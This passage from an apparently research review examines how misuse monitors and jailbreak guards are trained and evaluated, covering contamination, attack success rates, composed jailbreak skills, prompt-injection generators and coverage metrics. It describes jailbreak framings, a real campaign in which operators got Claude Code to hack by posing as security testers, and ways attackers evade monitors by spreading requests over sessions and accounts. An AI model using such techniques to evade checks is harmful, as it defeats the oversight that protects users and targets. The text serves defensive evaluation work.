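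The largest drops are among the guards that did best on public prompts. Their developers may have trained on the test prompts or close variants, which is known as contamination. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so developers had time to collect them. But the guards may instead have learned the general style of public jailbreaks without seeing these particular ones. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

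Difficulty probably also explains part of the gap, because the private prompts use professional framings and are less explicit. The guards got 96.8% of the business-framed prompts wrong on average, and the best guard caught only 25% of them. Karne's rewrites show that changing only the wording of a request can produce a drop this large. The larger Llama Guard's results are consistent with this explanation, because a guard that misses four fifths of the public prompts may catch only the most explicit prompts in either set.

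The labels are also open to question. In one private attack, a supposed supplier asks about the process for accessing a supplier database. Another prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering. A guard could reasonably allow either one. The labellers of the private prompts agreed closely, but they may have known what the prompts were meant to test. The prompts were written to try framings that seemed likely to work, so they aren't a random sample of new misuse.

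A better test would vary the prompts' novelty and framing separately. Researchers could write new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones and also rewrite the public ones with professional framings. Low recall on the new prompts would suggest contamination, while low recall on the rewritten ones would suggest that professional framing makes misuse harder to detect. Testing whether guards recognise a new kind of harm would require a third set of prompts.

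### When attack success rates are comparable

Attack success rates pose similar problems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable when both are valid estimates of the same kind of quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and what resources and how many attempts the attacker gets.

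They give an example from an earlier paper, in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts at each goal, and the second had one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in $K = 392$ attempts. It can therefore look better than an attack that works a third of the time but is tested with fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. A jailbreak tested with many attempts should have to beat simply repeating the plain prompt.

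The formula also applies to monitors. A monitor that catches 98% of attempts has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a developer who sees dozens of flags from one user can block the account. But a developer still can't compare one monitor's recall on single prompts with another's protection against a persistent attacker, because these are different quantities.

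Even with the same number of attempts, errors by the judge can distort a comparison. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system would measure 60%. If the same judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, it would measure 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so checking only its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. This could affect a comparison of two monitors if one of them lets through attacks whose answers are harder to judge.

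Some prompts that a test counts as harmful may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier evaluation had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were clearly allowed. Another prompt, listed under adult content, only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A monitor that correctly passes such prompts gets a worse score than one that flags them.

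Open human red teaming makes comparison harder still, because the attackers choose their own methods and keep adapting. Anthropic's two programmes used different models, questions and thresholds, so the jailbreak counts alone can't show whether the guards improved. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can be valuable without measuring anything, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists. If nobody finds an attack, the developer needs to know how many people tried, for how long, and which harms they were asked to pursue.

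## Whether new misuse is made of known parts

Even a well-designed test uses misuse that somebody has already written. A developer needs some reason to think later attacks will resemble earlier ones before expecting a monitor to catch them. The best reason available is that new attacks may mostly recombine skills attackers already use. If so, a generator can combine those skills in advance, and training on the results prepares the monitor for attacks nobody has written yet.

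Suppose one attacker gets a forged sick note by calling it a prop for a play, and another gets one by asking for a template with blanks to fill in. An attacker who asks for a blank template to use as a stage prop combines two known methods into a new attack.

### A dictionary of attack skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, tested this idea on jailbreaks from 32 papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. They took pairs of a plain harmful request and its disguised version, and extracted 16,901 skills used in the disguises, with many repeats. For example, two separate attack methods present the request as academic work.

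They then compressed the skills into a sparse dictionary. In the standard form of this technique, each skill is an embedding $s_j$, and the algorithm looks for a small set of basis vectors, the columns of $D$, and weights $a_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \lVert s_j - D a_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert a_j \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, so each skill uses only a few dictionary entries. Dabas and colleagues ended up with about 397 entries, which they call primitives, and gave each one a name and a definition.

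Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. Reconstructing an unseen skill took five to seven primitives on average. A score for how well the primitives explained unseen skills rose as more attacks were added to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They read this plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

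### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues' training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites plain harmful requests to combine several primitives. One example combines a request for runnable code with a story that gives the user some authority. After training on these requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B both responded less harmfully to unseen attacks, without a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests. An open model trained this way resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. Training worked better when it covered more primitives and when it combined more of them in one prompt.

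ASCoT trains the model that answers requests, so its benefit for monitors is inferred. The inference is reasonable for guards, because they read the same text and also have to recognise a request under several layers of disguise. Qi and colleagues' guard, which trained on a growing pool of strategies, also missed fewer attacks from unseen families than a guard trained on a fixed pool. But a monitor has to either flag or pass an ambiguous request, while an answering model can give a partial, harmless reply. A monitor's harmless training data would also need to contain the same combinations, according to Karne's rule.

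### Too many combinations to list

With 400 parts there are 79,800 pairs, over 10 million triples and about 83 billion sets of five. If a developer generates 100,000 examples, each with three parts chosen at random, each part will appear about 750 times and about 98% of the pairs will appear at least once. But the examples will include less than 1% of the triples, so the monitor will have to generalise to the rest.

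Whether it can depends on how the parts interact. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove a result about classifiers that face new combinations of known attributes. They assume that each attribute $z_i$ of an input $x$ contributes its own energy term:

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i)\Big).$$

Take two attributes, the document that the user wants and the framing. The training data contain plain requests for sick notes, plain requests for parking permits, and requests for sick notes as stage props. Nobody has yet asked for a parking permit as a stage prop. Up to a constant, its total energy is

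$$E(\text{permit, prop}) = E(\text{permit, plain}) + E(\text{note, prop}) - E(\text{note, plain}).$$

Everything on the right comes from combinations in the data, so a classifier can infer the missing combination. In general, this works for any combination whose attribute vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of seen combinations, with weights that add up to one and may be negative.

If 400 skills really did combine this way, the plain request plus 400 versions with one skill each would determine every combination, and nobody would need to train on combinations. Dabas and colleagues found that training on combinations did help, so the ideal case does not fully hold in practice. The skills may interact, or ordinary training may not make use of the additive structure. Mahajan and colleagues had to adjust their classifier after training, because ordinary training leads a classifier to assign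 zero probability to combinations missing from its training data.

They also prove that a classifier cannot extend further than this, and their setting excludes entirely new attributes. The additive assumption is also doubtful for harm. A request for the layout of a clinic's letters and a list of the days somebody missed work are each harmless, but together they may amount to forgery.

### Could the reconstruction have failed?

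A description in words can be very flexible. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before setting their weights. If some primitives are as broad as "gives misleading context", a judge could find a reasonable fit for almost any attack.

Research on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn sparse dictionaries for a language model's activations, gives a reason to take this seriously. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, dictionaries with partly random values did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

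The same control would work for attack descriptions, although they are a different kind of data. A researcher could reconstruct the later skills from 397 earlier skills picked at random, or from a dictionary of ordinary sales techniques. If either did nearly as well as the learned primitives, the high scores would be weak evidence that attackers reuse a fixed set of skills. The plateau is also ambiguous, because a dictionary broad enough to describe anything would stop improving too.

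The choice of attacks probably favours the hypothesis too. The papers after the cutoff span only about three months. Researchers extend each other's methods and often test on the same harmful requests, so their attacks should have more in common than those of people who never publish. The dictionary also covers ways of disguising a request, so even a perfect reconstruction would be evidence about new framings, not new kinds of harm.

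Explaining an attack afterwards is also much easier than preparing for it. The reconstruction searches for primitives that match a finished attack, while a generator has to produce useful combinations without knowing what the attack will be. The ASCoT results are therefore better evidence, because training on the wrong combinations could have left the models just as vulnerable to later attacks.

### Two cases from real use

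Another check is to see whether an earlier list would have contained misuse that really happened. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a suitable list. It sorts 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024 into 18 tactics, ten that exploit what AI systems can do and eight that attack the systems themselves.

The first case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source software, and the group's own software mainly connected them to the model. To get Claude to cooperate,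 the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Most of this fits in the 2024 list. The false story fits under jailbreaking, and the automation under "scaling and amplification", which covers automating workflows. But Marchal and colleagues illustrate that tactic with mass emails to legislators. A generator working from their entry would probably have written requests for spam and fake accounts, which would do little to prepare a monitor for an automated break-in.

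A specialised list covers the parts of an attack better, but still misses how they are combined. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the actions of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. All 13,873 recorded actions fit an existing category, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides by itself what to do next. One actor, GTG-1002, used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk actors used more than 30, so counting known techniques would not have singled it out.

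The perfect fit for individual actions is weaker evidence than it seems. Guru and colleagues selected accounts detailed enough to map onto the catalogue, which may have left out activity that was hard to describe in the catalogue's terms. They could also study only the accounts that Anthropic's safeguards and investigators had found.

The second case is a campaign to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes it to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and counts more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The operators used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's written reasoning, which became training data for Alibaba's own models. Their requests included ordinary technical work such as software engineering, with a fixed instruction added to make Claude write out its reasoning.

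The closest entry in the 2024 list is "model extraction", which Marchal and colleagues define as obtaining a model's parameters, hyperparameters or architecture. Copying a model's behaviour from its answers involves none of these. Someone could stretch the entry to fit in hindsight, but a generator that followed the definition would have written quite different requests. Once a developer knew about the fixed instruction, they could easily train a monitor to spot it, at least until the operators changed it.

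These cases are consistent with only a weak form of the recombination hypothesis, because nearly every step was familiar but neither list included the whole combination. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases for being notable and novel, so they probably overstate how often misuse falls outside an existing list. One case in the same collection fits the 2024 list well. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas posed as real people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio combined the listed tactic of inventing online personas with automation.

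### Harm spread over many requests

The right category would not have helped a monitor much with the dating apps. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception and the payments were not visible in any single exchange. In another case, someone buying goods for Russian defence customers sent requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane by itself.

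*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtained remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do. If the dishonest requests have the same distribution as the honest ones, a monitor that flags 1% of the honest requests will also flag 1% of the dishonest ones, whatever its training data. Training it on synthetic cover letters labelled as harmful would only make it flag more applicants of both kinds.

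The monitor therefore needs input from more than one session. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has enabled the system to produce over many sessions, instead of looking for intent in each one. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, which *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses. To train monitors like these, a generator would have to write whole sequences of requests and label each sequence by its combined result.

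This is another form of the counting problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes sequences in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the attack. If five messages out of 50 belong to an attack, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five. The benchmark also treats the full set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give the monitor a complete list of the intents that a set of messages might serve.

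Sometimes even the whole conversation does not show whether the user intends harm. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to new poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that text alone cannot reliably reveal intent in such work, and that access to the strongest biological capabilities should depend on who the user is.

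### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Learning theory sets a more general limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It then chooses a detector $h$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$. Detection is learnable for a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of possible situations if

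$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. Each situation $D$ consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the proportions in which they occur, and $R_D(h)$ is the detector's expected error there. A single algorithm has to approach the best possible error in every situation.

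Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the collection contains every situation and $\mathcal{H}$ offers at least two different ways to divide familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose harmless requests are the familiar data, and 20% of harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones use the same texts with the same frequencies. If a share $\alpha$ of traffic is harmful, the lowest possible error is $0.2\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. A monitor reaches it by passing the shared texts when most traffic is harmless and flagging them when most is harmful, but the training data contain no information about $\alpha$. A developer who already knows that misuse is rare can pass all the shared texts, but will miss all the misuse among them.

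Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable for the collection of all situations without overlap when three conditions hold:

1. For every input, at least one detector in $\mathcal{H}$ would call it unfamiliar.
2. $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible way.
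3. There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept as familiar.

Common neural networks meet the first two. The third can hold for embeddings, which vary continuously, but it fails for texts of limited length, because there are only finitely many. However, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC that also applies to finite sets. It requires that for every input, some available scoring rule ranks that input as the least familiar. Detection is then not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules' pairwise comparisons. Even if $d$ were a billion, this threshold would be less than a trillion inputs, far fewer than the number of possible 20-token texts.

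These are worst-case results, and most misuse monitors train on some harmful examples, so the theorems apply most directly to kinds of misuse for which the developer has no examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. One is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart, so the detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a familiar example and reject the rest. Detection is also learnable if the two distributions don't overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth density. In both cases, the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution unless the familiar data also stay within a region of limited size.

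Separation by a fixed distance is plausible for photographs of clearly different things, but much less so for misuse, because a request for a forged sick note may differ by only a few words from a request for a genuine one.

Synthetic examples replace the missing data with a guess about what new misuse will look like. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, point out that earlier methods assumed their training outliers represented the whole boundary with normal data, which may be unrealistic. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that using a more diverse set of outliers gives an upper bound on the error that is at least as low. The proof assumes that the more diverse set contains all the old outliers, so it doesn't apply if a developer replaces old examples instead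 of adding to them. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced old examples with new ones in one detector's stored set, its recall on other attacks fell.

The main generators make different guesses.

| Way of generating examples | What has to be true of new misuse |
|---|---|
| Sampling close to known examples | It lies among the known examples of its category in the embedding space |
| Sampling away from known examples | It lies in the regions that the sampler reaches, and the harm score still works there |
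| Writing from a policy | A listed category includes it, and the model's version resembles what users send |
| Training an attacker | It resembles inputs that beat the current monitor, and the judge recognises it as harmful |
| Paraphrase and proliferation | It keeps a known request or a known strategy |
| Combining skills | It uses known skills, which work in much the same way when combined |

One of these guesses can be wrong when another is right, so it makes sense to use more than one generator. For example, the attacker's judge may recognise a kind of harm that the policy omits. But no approach in the table enables a monitor to catch the honest-looking cover letters if it reads only one request at a time.

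## Measuring diversity and coverage against a list of known harms

Using several generators adds variety, but a developer still has to check what the combined dataset contains. One way is to sort the examples by a taxonomy (an organised list of known harms or attack methods) and count the entries that have examples. Other measures compare the texts with each other or with real misuse. All of these take much less work than training a monitor on every candidate dataset and testing it on unfamiliar misuse, but it is less clear how well they predict the result of that test.

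### Cells filled, and how evenly

Suppose the taxonomy is a grid that crosses five kinds of harm with two framings, which makes ten cells. If $n_c$ of the $N$ examples fall into cell $c$, and there are $C$ cells, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mathbf{1}[n_c > 0], \qquad \text{Gini–Simpson index} = 1 - \sum_c \Big(\frac{n_c}{N}\Big)^2.$$

Coverage is the share of cells with at least one example. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two examples drawn at random with replacement come from different cells.

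| Dataset of 100 examples | Coverage | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in one cell, one in each of the other nine | 100% | 0.17 |
| 20 in each of five cells | 50% | 0.80 |
| Ten in each of the ten cells | 100% | 0.90 |

The first dataset has full coverage, but nine of its cells have only one example each, which is very little for a monitor to learn from. The second is far more even but has no examples in half of the cells. A developer needs both numbers to tell these problems apart.

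Another useful measure is how much new data change each cell's share. *StepSafe* (2026) reports these changes for 512 added records of AI agents breaking safety rules. The share of reporting faults grew by a factor of 7.9 and that of incident-response failures by a factor of 3.2, while the most common categories lost share. Readers need the original shares to interpret these factors, since a category that grows eightfold from 0.1% is still below 1%.

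### Repeated wording

N-gram diversity needs no taxonomy. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the measure joins all the texts together and adds up the share of n-grams that are distinct, for lengths one to four:

$$\text{NGD} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}.$$

The maximum is 4. Three tiny datasets of two requests each show what it rewards.

| Requests | N-gram diversity |
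|---|---|
| "forge a clinic letter", twice | 2.54 |
| "forge a clinic letter" and "forge a parking permit" | 3.61 |
| "forge a clinic letter" and "fake my doctor's note" | 4.00 |

The last pair gets the top score even though both requests have the same aim. The middle pair covers two different documents but loses points for repeating "forge a".

The compression ratio is the size of the joined text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends this measure because it is fast to compute and correlates strongly with most n-gram measures.

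Both measures depend on text length. In the same paper, full news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62 and an n-gram diversity of 2.64. The first three sentences of those articles scored 2.37 and 3.04, so they appear more diverse although the same journalists wrote them. A generator can likewise appear more diverse by writing shorter requests. Gzip also finds repeats only within about 32 kilobytes, or fewer than 200 requests of 30 words, so it misses most of the copies in a large shuffled dataset.

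### Distance between meanings

Embeddings can detect that "clinic letter" and "doctor's note" are similar. If $u_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length one, the mean distance between pairs is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - u_i \cdot u_j\big).$$

This average can be high even when many of the texts are copies. If 100 texts form ten groups of ten identical copies, and the groups' embeddings are at right angles to each other, the mean distance is 0.91. If all 100 embeddings were at right angles, the mean would be 1.00, only slightly higher even though there would be ten times as many distinct texts.

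The Vendi score handles this case better. The matrix with entries $u_i \cdot u_j / N$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to one, and the score is $e$ raised to the power of their entropy, $\sum_i \lambda_i \ln(1/\lambda_i)$. It can be read as an effective number of distinct texts, and would be 10 for the first dataset and 100 for the second.

The distance between two examples depends on what their embeddings represent. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder before computing embeddings, so that they could compare methods of prompt injection. A developer looking for new kinds of harm would instead keep the goal and remove the framing. Without a step like this, a high score could come from any of the three degrees of novelty.

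### Closeness to real misuse

None of the measures so far checks whether the examples are realistic, and a generator that produces varied nonsense could do well on several of them. A developer with some confirmed misuse cases $r_1, \dots, r_M$, kept apart from the seed examples, can ask how many have a generated example $x_i$ nearby:

$$\text{reference recall}(\rho) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_i d(r_j, x_i) \le \rho\Big].$$

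If 30 of 50 real cases have a generated neighbour within distance $\rho$, reference recall is 60%. A large enough $\rho$ would make it 100%, so the developer has to fix $\rho$ in advance, perhaps at the typical distance from a real case to its nearest real neighbour. The developer also has to measure recall for the seed examples alone, because if that is already 54%, the generator has added only six percentage points.

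A generated text can be close to a real case and still have the wrong label. For example, a request for a genuine sick note could be labelled as misuse because it resembles real requests for fake ones. The real cases also include only misuse that somebody caught, so generators score higher on this measure when they imitate what monitors and investigators already find.

### How quickly a grid fills

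Cell counts are the easiest of these measures to maximize. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) generated attacks on AI agents that keep instructions and memories between tasks. Its grid crosses nine risk categories with 12 attack strategies, giving 108 cells. In one setting, the attack tries to plant malicious instructions in the agent's stored files. In the other, the instructions are already there, and the test is whether they trigger harm. The first 500 successful samples covered every category and strategy, filling more than 95 cells in the trigger setting and more than 65 in the planting setting.

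Random sampling gives a useful baseline. If all $C$ cells are equally likely, the expected number filled after $N$ samples is

$$C\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{C}\Big)^{N}\right).$$

If every combination were equally likely, about 100 random samples would fill 65 of the 108 combinations, and about 230 would fill 95. Seeing all nine categories would take only about 25 samples on average, and seeing all 12 strategies about 37. Real attacks succeed more often in some combinations than in others, so filling them was harder than these figures suggest. Even so, covering every category and strategy within 500 successes is weak evidence of diversity, and the combination counts are more informative.

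The formula also gives 107 filled cells after 500 samples, so coverage would be almost the same for a dataset of 500 examples as for one of 500,000. Counting a cell as filled only when it has at least 50 examples would delay this saturation. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct successful combinations of consequence, method and environment instead of reporting only a percentage. This count can keep rising as the search finds new consequences.

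A finer grid also fills more slowly, but the result then depends on how its author divided the categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers into a taxonomy of 507 entries and groups those entries into a grid of 24 cells. Three public benchmarks covered at most six cells, or 25%. Those six cells contain about 80% of the entries, so weighting cells by their number of entries raises the same benchmarks' coverage to about 80%. The higher figure is generous because it counts every entry in a cell as covered if a benchmark touches that cell. HarmBench, one of the three, has 18 attack methods but is counted as covering 364 entries.

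Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage as well as lower it, although Iyer and colleagues state that it can only lower it. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in one row. If that row were split into two and HarmBench covered four cells in each, the benchmarks would cover ten of 30 cells, or 33%.

A filled cell can also contain very different techniques. Sixty of the 507 entries each cover at least ten distinct techniques, and the broadest covers 126. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) shows the reverse problem, where a category has many benchmarks that test under similar conditions. All nine of its multi-agent safety benchmarks use sandboxes and restricted tools.

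### Harms with no cell

Suppose that all 20 tail requests in the million-request example involve harms that the taxonomy omits. Even if the developer filled every cell, the monitor would still miss 14 of the 20. If somebody then added a row for one of these harms, coverage would fall, although the data and the monitor had not changed. Coverage is the share of listed cells that contain examples, so leaving out harms that have no examples makes it look better.

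New attacks keep falling outside existing lists. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, a rate that has been fairly stable since 2024. They treat the figure as approximate, partly because their automated extraction tends to miss obscure attacks. The figure also describes techniques in published papers, not the share of real misuse that falls outside the taxonomy. That share is closer to the missing mass and cannot be estimated by counting filled cells.

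A labeller may also put an unfamiliar case in an existing cell, where its novelty goes unnoticed. For example, a labeller would probably have put the campaign to copy Claude's abilities under "model extraction", a cell that a generator could already have filled with quite different requests. Such cases are easier to notice if the list has an "other" category and a person reads what lands in it. But an empty "other" category is weak evidence that the list is complete, since a generator working from the list is unlikely to produce anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that finding no risks in red teaming does not imply that the risks are low.

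### One taxonomy for writing and scoring

Coverage is especially easy to inflate when the generator works from the same taxonomy used to measure it. Li, Hu and colleagues gave their generator a count of samples for each combination and told it to favour combinations with few samples. This is a sensible way to spread out the data, but it means the final count partly measures how well the generator followed instructions.

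Damianakis and Psounis use their generator, AutoPI, to try to write an injection for each of 132 entries in a taxonomy. The entries are grouped into 34 broader techniques. They measure coverage as the share of entries or techniques with at least one successful attack. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 techniques, and the best competing generator, PIMiner, covered 22.

A language model labelled each attack three times from its text alone, so that the score didn't depend on which entry the generator was given. A label counted if at least two of the three runs agreed. For successful attacks that AutoPI wrote from an entry, the labels included that entry in 73% of cases and its broader technique in 78%. The comparison also used equal numbers of successes, because a generator with more successes has more chances to fill cells. Embedding diversity was measured with two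 encoders.

| Measure | AutoPI | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques, all successes | 31 | 22 |
| Techniques, 98 successes each | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| Mean embedding distance, first encoder | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Vendi score, first encoder | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Mean embedding distance, second encoder | 0.48–0.50 | 0.53 |
| Vendi score, second encoder | 10.6–11.8 | 13.9 |

At equal sample size, AutoPI's lead shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, so many of its extra techniques appear in only a few successes. On the measures that use no taxonomy, its lead is small or reversed, though it led on all of these measures when the comparison left out scenarios that a simple fixed attack could break. Its attacks are therefore probably more varied, but by less than the counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest.

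Labelling the texts blind does not remove the circularity entirely, because the taxonomy still determines which differences count. A competing method that produced a new technique outside the taxonomy would get no credit for it. Scoring the attacks with a second taxonomy that the generator had never used would be a stronger check, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different values. Adding an irrelevant opening or changing capital letters can raise embedding measures of diversity without changing the technique.

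Coverage of successful attacks also depends on the target model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) notes that high coverage can mean either a better generator or a less safe target. AutoPI's technique count fell from 31 to nine against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, although part of that drop comes from fewer test scenarios and a stricter labelling rule. A developer who wants to know what a training set contains should count every example with a valid harmful label, whether or not it succeeded against a particular model.

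### From diversity to detection

The most direct test of whether these measures predict a better classifier comes from Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. Activation steering makes a model produce unwanted text by changing its activations instead of its prompt. They took 128 pairs of examples, one showing a fault and one not, and recorded the model's activations on each. In the simplest of their four methods, the average difference between the two groups is the steering vector $v$. While the model writes a response to an ordinary prompt, the procedure repeatedly changes its activations $h$ to

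$$h + \lambda v,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes harder towards the fault.

They studied four faults: hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), toxicity, and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document does not support). These are faults in a model's responses rather than harmful requests from users, so the findings apply only indirectly to misuse monitors.

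For each fault, they replaced all the real faulty responses in a training set with steered ones from OLMo-2-7B and kept the real acceptable responses. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on this modified set to detect the fault, then tested it on real responses. For comparison, they trained detectors on responses OLMo wrote when given a carefully tuned prompt to produce the fault. They used four steering methods at seven strengths, for a total of 28 steered runs per fault.

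| Fault | AUROC, real data | AUROC, prompted data | AUROC, best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 runs. Deshpande and colleagues also report 41 of 136, which adds 24 runs that steered only one layer of the model. All 24 concerned unfaithfulness, where steering already worked best, so 29 of 112 is the fairer figure.

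The best steered run did better than prompting on three faults, but this compares the best of 28 test results with a single prompting result. If a developer had picked the run with the highest AUROC on separate validation data, steering would have done better on only two, sycophancy and unfaithfulness. Real data was better than either kind of synthetic data in every case.

Stronger steering generally made the fault more pronounced but the responses less coherent and less varied. Variety across a set of responses, measured by compression, fell as $\lambda$ increased in seven of eight combinations of fault and model, all except sycophancy on the 7-billion-parameter model. A detector trained on heavily steered text may therefore learn to recognise incoherent, repetitive writing rather than the fault.

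To find a warning sign for this, Deshpande and colleagues scored small samples from each setting for success (how strongly the fault appears), coherence and diversity. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/s + 1/c + 1/d}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, while three scores of 0.6 give 0.6. The next table shows how each signal correlated with the trained detector's AUROC across the 28 runs.

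| Fault | Success | Coherence | Harmonic mean of success and coherence | Harmonic mean with n-gram diversity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | +0.81 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | +0.88 | +0.08 | +0.43 |

Success alone is a bad guide to detector quality, since the settings that produced the strongest faults gave the worst detectors. Only the three-part mean and its close variants correlate positively with AUROC for all four faults. The mean's correlations are moderate at best and account for 7% to 18% of the variation in AUROC. Coherence alone was a much better guide for three faults but correlated negatively with AUROC for sycophancy. In the single-layer runs on unfaithfulness, the three-part mean did better, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65.

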